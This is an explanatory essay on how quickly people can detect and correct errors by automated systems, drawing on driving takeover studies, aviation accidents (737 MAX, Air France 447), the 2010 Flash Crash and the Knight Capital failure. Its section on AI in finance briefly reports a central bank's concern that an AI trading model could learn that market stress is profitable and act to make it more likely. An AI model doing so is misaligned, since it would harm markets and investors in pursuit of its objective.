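# The Speed of Automated Decisions and People's Ability to Notice and Correct Errors

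## How quickly can people notice a machine's error and act on it?

To correct a machine's error, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a remedy and carry it out. The remedy then takes time to work. Response time is the whole period from the start of the error until the correction takes effect. Experiments rarely measure all of it. Psychologists and engineers have mostly measured the stages with a clear start and end, which tend to be the short ones.

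The shortest is the reaction to a signal that someone is already waiting for. David Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen. The mean came to 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for delays in the equipment. Braking a car takes longer, and how much longer depends heavily on what the driver expects. Marc Green (2000), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, reviewed the research on brake reactions and arrived at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a driver who knows that the signal is coming. For an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, his estimate was about 1.25 seconds, and for a real surprise, such as an object moving into the car's path, about 1.5. The foot travels the same distance each time, so most of the difference is the price of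 not expecting the event. (The 650 milliseconds that some researchers have proposed as a human threshold for markets belongs at the alert end of this scale.)

### Taking back the wheel

People take even longer to respond when driving is automated, because the person at the wheel is no longer driving. Engineers classify these systems using levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the dashboard.

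Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request to take over, or from the critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The mean of 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. Because the standard deviation is calculated from averages, it understates how much individual drivers varied. On average, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a large red stop sign in one experiment and nearly 20 seconds to intervene in another, where the car began a 60-second countdown.

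Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, and Zhang and colleagues used these comparisons to calculate what lengthened or shortened the time. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
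| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of none | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

A time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment when the system reaches its limit. The top row shows that drivers with a larger budget were slower to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do, since people with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The figure of 2.72 seconds is therefore not a fixed human reaction time.

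The average takeover time in these experiments is probably shorter than in ordinary driving, because the reported means exclude drivers who never reacted, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first. Nearly all the studies used simulators, though, which may lengthen the average because drivers who know that nobody can get hurt have less reason to hurry. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. This comparison also needs care, because the people in those cars were largely test drivers, whose job was to expect trouble.

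Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, as Liang and colleagues stress, so a time budget based on the mean is too short for slower drivers. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive any safe time budget from their data, arguing that crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

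A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* (2025), partly agrees with the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues. It also found that alerts shorten takeover time (by about 65 per cent, a far larger effect than in 2019) and that drivers use extra time when they have it. But it associates heavy traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones, while the earlier analysis found the opposite in both cases. Because the experiments vary so much, the direction of the smaller effects is still uncertain.

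### What the first touch of the controls shows

All these figures measure the time until the driver's first input, but researchers disagree about what counts as that input. Some use the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands returning to the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, use the first conscious input, which experimenters usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. The choice matters because the time to physical readiness hardly changes between easy and difficult situations, and Liang and colleagues suggest that it is closer to a reflex. Even the stricter threshold can count a reflex as a conscious input, since a startled jerk of the wheel can easily exceed 2 degrees.

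*When Context Dominates* (2026) says that to take over successfully, a driver must regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and physically re-engage with the controls. Drivers who use the controls quickly can do so at the expense of awareness and interpretation. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Part of this must be because the situations that required quick takeovers were more dangerous. Even so, a short takeover time can't be treated as a sign of safety.

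Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied how drivers take over from Level 2 systems on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver's input began before the system switched off.

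In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at switch-off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after switch-off than at any point in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

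Time to collision falls partly because of arithmetic, since a gap that closes at constant speed shortens it whatever the driver has understood. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, time to collision starts to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, that is about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. The recordings therefore don't prove that drivers were confused, but they do show that danger can keep growing after a person has control, and that takeover time leaves out this last part of the response. They also include only drivers who did step in.

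### The ten seconds in the UN rule

The main international rule for cars that ask the driver to take over is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited such systems to 60 kilometres per hour and now permits up to 130. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can bring it to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

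Ten seconds is more than three times the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and a little under 100 in the mean takeover time. Ten seconds is also longer than the 7-second budget that many experimenters use as a standard. In the preprint of their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tabulated the budgets that researchers recommended after testing various lengths. These ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, so ten is in the middle. Some drivers need longer, however. Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 experiment, cited by Wang and Zhou, recorded takeover times of between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

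A driver in that slow tail is not necessarily in danger under the UN rule, because the car can do something safe while it waits. This probably protects the driver more than a few extra seconds would. But the ten seconds start with the demand, which the car issues only if its system has detected a problem. A car that misreads a lane marking and steers along the wrong line issues no demand. The driver then has to notice the error without a warning and correct it in whatever time the road conditions allow.

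### Why watching makes people slower

In research on driving, the least well measured part of response time is how long people take to notice an error without an alarm. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 video clips of automated cars braking sharply, weaving or choosing a wrong lane. They report that two-thirds of the people recruited online to watch the clips failed to recognise the risk beforehand. This is weak evidence about people in a moving car, who have more at stake but may also be looking at a phone.

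The evidence from older research on vigilance is stronger. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed more echoes as a watch went on. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step each second and occasionally made a double step, at which the observer had to press a key. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that observers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Rest breaks prevented the decline, and so did telling observers after each signal whether they had caught it.

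Mackworth counted missed signals rather than measuring response times, but a miss is the worst outcome for response time because the error continues until something else draws attention to it. His percentages may not apply to driving, since a clock face is duller to watch than a motorway. But his signals came a dozen times each half-hour, while a good driving system may go weeks without a serious error, which may make errors easier to miss. The safety operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had this kind of monitoring job.

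Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails, which people do badly. She added that the operator's skills fade from lack of use, even though handling a failure takes more skill than usual.

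She observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. She also observed that automatic control can mask a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is already beyond control. By then, much of the time to respond has passed.

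A third delay arises when the operator notices something but does not know what the machine is doing. Modern autopilots have many modes and can switch between them without a command. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1995) described how pilots lose track of the active mode and are then surprised when the aircraft behaves correctly for the mode it is in. The pilot then has to work out what the automation is doing before looking for a remedy. The takeover experiments, in which the car hands over all control at once, barely address this problem.

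### Two aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

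Boeing assumed, in line with US certification guidance, that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure of the US House of Representatives (2020) found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the company had evidence to the contrary. In a simulator session during development, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

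The four seconds might have been reasonable for an isolated fault. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the failed sensor that caused it. In the real flights, the same bad reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude. The crews had to decide which of several apparent problems to treat first. MCAS could move the stabiliser for a little over nine seconds at a time. It stopped when a pilot trimmed against it and started again five seconds after the pilot let go. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than twenty times, and that crew's manuals did not describe MCAS.

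The Ethiopian pilots did know about MCAS, because Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions after the first crash. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019), the first activation began at 05:40:00. A pilot trimmed against it 12 seconds later, a second activation followed at 05:40:20, and at about 05:40:35 the crew cut off electric power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required. They had noticed the problem, diagnosed it and taken the prescribed step in 35 seconds, with a stall warning active throughout. But by then the nose was so heavy and the aircraft so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored the power a few minutes later, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew, who it thought could have recovered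 with the existing procedures. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the controls heavier. Even if the NTSB was right, MCAS should not have been designed around a four-second response.

Air France flight 447 is a clearer example of the difference between noticing a fault and understanding it. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic. According to the French investigators' final report (BEA, 2012), the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. One pilot took the controls within about a second, and within eleven seconds the other had correctly identified the fault, saying, "We've lost the speeds." This was a good result by any measure of takeover time.

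But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and kept it up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute. At one stage the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later the warning became misleading, because the computers rejected the sensor data at very low measured speeds and silenced the warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back. The aircraft struck the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died. The BEA concluded that the crew had never identified the stall.

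### What training and alarms can shorten

The usual remedies are better alarms and more training, and the evidence supports both for certain stages. Alarms help people notice errors sooner. In comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a takeover request shortened drivers' response time by about half a second, and a sound or vibration shortened it by well over a second compared with a light alone, which a driver looking elsewhere may miss. Alarms work only for faults that the machine can detect. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself had failed, and the 737 MAX crews faced a related problem, in which alarms worked as designed but used false data.

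Alarms do much less to help people understand what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded no faster to requests that indicate where the hazard is, but allowed that such requests might improve what drivers do next. Several alarms at once can make a problem take longer to diagnose, as the NTSB argued about the 737 MAX.

Training helps people choose and carry out a response faster, provided that the failure resembles one they rehearsed. The one-second gain at a second takeover is an example. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) presented 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with emergencies both in the familiar form of a training session and without warning. In the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same events came as a surprise, their responses were less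 appropriate and varied widely. Casner and colleagues concluded that training should be less predictable. That would probably help, but training cannot make people expect a rare failure on the day it happens or keep them alert through dozens of uneventful hours of watching.

Physical actions also take time. A driver may have to put down a phone, and the car needs time to slow after the driver brakes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a low mean takeover time should not necessarily be a design target. They preferred giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or warnings sent between cars.

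## What happens when trading programs err faster than traders can respond?

Computer programs carry out most trading in financial markets. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that they accounted for 92 per cent of US share volume in 2019. A person usually decides what to buy or sell and sets some limits, and the program then chooses the moment, size and exchange for each order. The program's latency, the time it takes to make and carry out one decision, can be very short. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) described a chip, new at the time, that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, roughly 300,000 times faster than an alert person can press a button.

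Trading programs place orders too fast for people to approve each one. People instead watch totals, such as the firm's positions and its profit or loss, and step in when these look wrong. How well this works depends on what the program can do before someone steps in. US regulators investigated two failures, in 2010 and 2012, in enough detail to show this.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Much of it concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

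Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent, and standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Traders call the supply of willing buyers and sellers liquidity. When liquidity is low, a sale of a given size lowers the price more.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staffs did not name the company, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces their summary alongside a New York Times article, identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. In an earlier sale of similar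 size, the company's traders had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

The 9 per cent rule is weak because volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can rise without anyone new wanting to own them. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sells s contracts this minute, the total volume is B + ms, and next minute it sells 0.09(B + ms). Its sales settle at about 0.099B a minute if m = 1, and at about 0.164B if m = 5, which is two-thirds more although no extra buyer has appeared. Above m = 11 they would grow without limit. The real market was more complicated, but the program did sell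 faster as the trading around it intensified.

High-frequency trading firms bought much of what was sold early on. Their programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long. The firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, over 33 per cent of the market's volume. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

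With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent. Most of that drop took about half a second, too little time for a trader who saw it begin to decide how to respond.

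At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The halt was triggered by Stop Logic, a circuit breaker (a rule that automatically halts activity once it passes a set limit). Stop Logic acts when the latest price would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level) that would move the price outside a fixed range. For the E-Mini, that range was six points either way. During the halt, traders and their programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose by about 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in three minutes.

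### What the pauses did

The five-second halt was far too short for traders to work out why the market was falling. Drivers in experiments took about half that long on average to take over from automation, and they only had to touch the controls. The staffs reported that selling pressure eased during the halt and buying interest increased, and many of the new orders probably came from programs. The halt seems to have helped by breaking a chain in which each fall led to more selling, without anyone having to understand the cause.

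The fund's program kept selling while the price rose. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier pace. Heavy selling was therefore not enough by itself to make the market crash. The crash also depended on a shortage of buyers, who had since returned.

The price might have turned without the halt, and one event isn't enough to tell. Stop Logic had already halted the E-Mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008, when market conditions looked similar, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

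In the share market, pauses probably made matters worse. At about 2:45, automated systems paused at many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, because prices had moved past preset thresholds. Firms build in these pauses so that staff can assess the market before trading resumes. The staff had to judge whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how close the firm was to its risk limits, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave it with a lopsided position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their stocks.

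Each firm had given its own people time to think, but everyone else's orders kept arriving. Sell orders that found no real buyer were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post far from the market price because they must always quote one. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The halt in Chicago, by contrast, had stopped everyone trading the E-Mini at once.

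The New York Stock Exchange also had a rule that slowed trading in a stock after a sharp price move. Some critics thought the rule had deepened the falls, because orders went to other exchanges instead of waiting. Its defenders thought it had given buyers time to arrive. The preliminary report left the question open.

By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. After the close, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from earlier ones, but they let a sale at 40 per cent below the earlier price stand. For investors whose trades were cancelled, the time to harm, meaning the time until nobody can prevent or undo it, lasted into the evening.

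### Who or what caused it

The final report gives the fund's sell program a leading role. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report came out, that there was "no one culprit". The report's figures are consistent with both views. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, of which the program sold about 35,000, and investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program, buying would have slightly exceeded selling, which makes the program look decisive. But some of those buyers must have bought only because the price had dropped, and other investors together sold more than the program did.

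Critics also blamed the high-frequency firms. Their programs traded on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days, so they had not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. But the firms' usual practice of selling off contracts quickly added to the fall.

The preliminary inquiry found no evidence of a "fat finger" error, in which someone types the wrong order, though a Citigroup trader caused a sell-off that way in 2022. In 2015 US prosecutors brought 22 charges against the trader Navinder Sarao. Encyclopedia.pub reports that he allegedly used spoofing programs on the E-Mini just before the crash. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give others a false picture of supply or demand. Sarao later pleaded guilty to two charges, which establishes that he misled the market on some occasions but not how much of the crash he caused.

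The price reached its lowest point thirteen minutes after the sell program started, so the fund company had plenty of time to stop the sale if it considered the sale a mistake. But the program was doing what its users had set it to do, and much of the harm came from how other firms' programs responded.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The error at Knight Capital was unmistakable, and staff saw its effects almost at once. Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

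Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a router, a program that could divide each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the child orders had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

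In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its router so that it could take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff, citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. If they had, they could have used almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost any money.

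When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is an average of about 1,480 trades a second, and nearly 19,000 for each customer order.

The main problem was poor monitoring and a lack of procedures, rather than slow reflexes. Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened, but the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their risk-monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect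 a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day of use. But the old code was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated Power Peg there too. The repair had turned a defect on one machine into a shared fault, meaning a fault present in many copies of a system.

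By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss depended on the prices at which Knight could later close them, so the same 45 minutes of trading might have cost more or less. The average of about $10 million a minute is therefore not the rate at which Knight was losing money during that time.

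Knight's own trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading volume while the price changed by over 10 per cent. A firm that buys on this scale pushes up the price it pays, then pushes the price down when it sells.

Knight accumulated $6.65 billion in positions over the 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that pace, an automatic stop would have acted within a second. A person who took a minute to notice the problem and cut the connection would have let through about $150 million of positions, a little over 2 per cent of the final total. The early pace was probably slower, because only one server was faulty then.

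Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system and checklist but did not consider more broadly whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. It also warned that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Speed made each minute so costly, but the problem lasted 45 minutes because staff could not identify the fault and nothing stopped the router while they tried.

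### Price jumps too short to interrupt

Both of these failures lasted for minutes, but Johnson and colleagues looked for events that end before anyone can intervene. They searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent that took less than 1.5 seconds and in which the price ticked at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 such moves, or roughly a dozen per trading day, including one that lasted 25 milliseconds.

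Johnson and colleagues then compared the sizes of shorter and longer jumps. Over longer periods, large price changes tend to follow a power law, in which the number of changes bigger than x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. They tested how well a power law fitted the sizes of all jumps that lasted at least a certain time. It fitted very well for jumps of a second or more. As they lowered the minimum duration, the fit quickly broke down, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes.

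They attribute this to people dropping out of the market at these speeds. They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities a person needs at least about a second to notice something and act. They infer that on shorter timescales, machines alone determine prices. They suggest that the threshold is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and react to a fall as fast as they can.

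They also offer a model of why a market of machines would be more erratic. Each of N traders watches the last m price movements and chooses among strategies for responding to them. The model allows 2^(m+1) strategies in total, and m is small because very fast programs have to be simple. When traders outnumber strategies, many use the same one and buy or sell together, so the typical price swing is proportional to N. With plenty of strategies, it grows roughly with the square root of N, so four times as many traders would only double it.

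The pattern in the data is more convincing than the inference about people. Johnson and colleagues did not know who had made the trades, and they acknowledged that other explanations might emerge. They report that other statistical measures show the same change. But short jumps were far more common than long ones, so the test had fewer events above one second, which made a curve harder to reject in that range.

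The human threshold is also less definite than it looks. The braking experiments showed that reaction time depends heavily on whether a person expects the signal, and a trader who has to understand a price fall before acting would need longer than a driver who only has to brake. A person can also cause a price jump without reacting to anything, for example by placing one large order in a thin market.

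Henrichs and colleagues applied the same rule to 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Faster machines do not explain all of the increase. On 28 January 2021 alone, there were 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze. In a short squeeze, rising prices force traders who have bet against a share to buy it back.

In both years jumps clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when liquidity is building up or draining away. On average, the gap between the best buying and selling prices had already begun to widen before a jump started. The largest changes in quoted prices also tended to follow small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of liquidity are the main cause, which would mean it hardly matters whether the trader is a person or a program. In their account, traders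 cancel orders, which leaves gaps between the prices on offer, and the next order makes the price jump across a gap. They cite earlier work in which 60 per cent of the jumps in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large order.

This is a good reason not to treat every sub-second jump as a machine's error. But Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full list of orders, so their explanation of the cancellations is partly conjecture, and they do not rule out other causes. Both accounts can also be true, since fast programs may make the liquidity disappear.

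Market rules may play a part too. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame mini flash crashes on the division of US trading among many exchanges and the aggressive use of intermarket sweep orders in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who uses sweep orders takes all those best prices at once and can then keep trading at worse prices on one exchange, even if better offers remain on another. Johnson and colleagues doubted that a faulty rule about crashes could explain their data, because upward spikes were about as common as crashes. That objection doesn't apply to sweep orders, which can push prices up or down.

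Whatever the cause, no person can interrupt a price jump that lasts 25 milliseconds. The direct harm is usually limited to a few trades in one stock at a bad price, which people can examine afterwards. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the jumps might precede a larger failure, as tiny cracks appear before a structure breaks. They pointed out that the ten stocks with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, in a period that included the 2008 crisis. But bank shares were under unusual strain in those years, so the jumps could just as well have been a symptom of that strain.

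### AI and the speed of market crises

The programs that failed in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules written by people. Central banks have begun to consider what could happen when trading programs learn their own strategies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using more advanced AI might take increasingly similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. This resembles the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, but the cause would be firms' reliance on similar models and data. The committee also considered whether an AI model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

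Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada address speed more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). In a crisis, each institution must choose between holding on, which steadies the market if others do the same, and selling before the others do. AI systems could make that choice much faster than a committee of executives. Danielsson and Uthemann think that AI might absorb small shocks but intensify severe crises, and have suggested that events that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

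Both works discuss possible crises rather than measuring one that AI has caused. If the prediction about timing is right, central bankers will run short of time as well as traders. Before making an emergency loan to a failing bank, officials must find out what it owns and owes, and they cannot do that in a few minutes.

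## Can other road users anticipate an automated vehicle's mistakes?

Other road users have fewer ways to respond to an automated car's errors than a driver or trader supervising an automated system has. They cannot switch the car off, and no alarm warns them when its software has misread the road. They can only predict the car's next move and leave some room in case they are wrong.

Drivers and pedestrians predict one another mainly from speed, position and habit. A car that slows early before a crossing will probably stop, and one that edges towards the centre line will probably turn. They can also see the same things, so when a ball rolls into the street, a driver two cars back expects the cars ahead to brake. These predictions fail when a car brakes for something nobody else can see, such as a sensor reading that its software has mistaken for an obstacle.

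Other road users also fail to anticipate mistakes when a car does not respond to something everyone can see. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled about 3,000 cars after several had driven past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A child who steps out in front of a stopped bus relies on traffic to stop, but a car that is going to drive past looks much like one that is about to brake until quite late.

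Human drivers do unexpected things too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a model to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and measured how far real vehicles departed from the prediction. Departures of more than five standard deviations were, on average, about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. Curves of the same general form fitted both human and automated driving. Anyone who judges by what cars normally do will therefore underestimate the chance of a sudden lurch from either kind of vehicle.

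### Sudden braking and the driver behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), one second (13.9 metres) apart. The front car is automated and brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, for no reason that the driver behind can see. That driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, Green's estimate for a real surprise, and then brakes equally hard.

When the rear car starts braking, 1.5 seconds after the front car, the front car is 9 metres per second slower (6 × 1.5), and the gap has shrunk by 6.75 metres (½ × 6 × 1.5²) to about 7.1 metres. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the rear car keeps closing at 9 metres per second and covers the remaining gap in 0.8 seconds. It hits the front car at a relative speed of about 32 kilometres per hour, 2.3 seconds after the front car began braking.

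If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the driver behind is sure to avoid a crash only when the gap is at least their speed multiplied by their reaction time. At 50 kilometres per hour, a surprised driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 20.8 metres. A driver who expects the braking and reacts in 0.7 seconds needs only 9.7 metres, and would have stopped in this example with about 4 metres to spare. A two-second gap would have been enough even for the surprised driver.

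Gentle braking is much less dangerous, and a car that hesitates in this way will annoy people more often than it causes a crash. If the front car slows at 2 metres per second squared, the gap is still more than 11 metres when the driver behind reacts, and the car behind is travelling only 3 metres per second faster.

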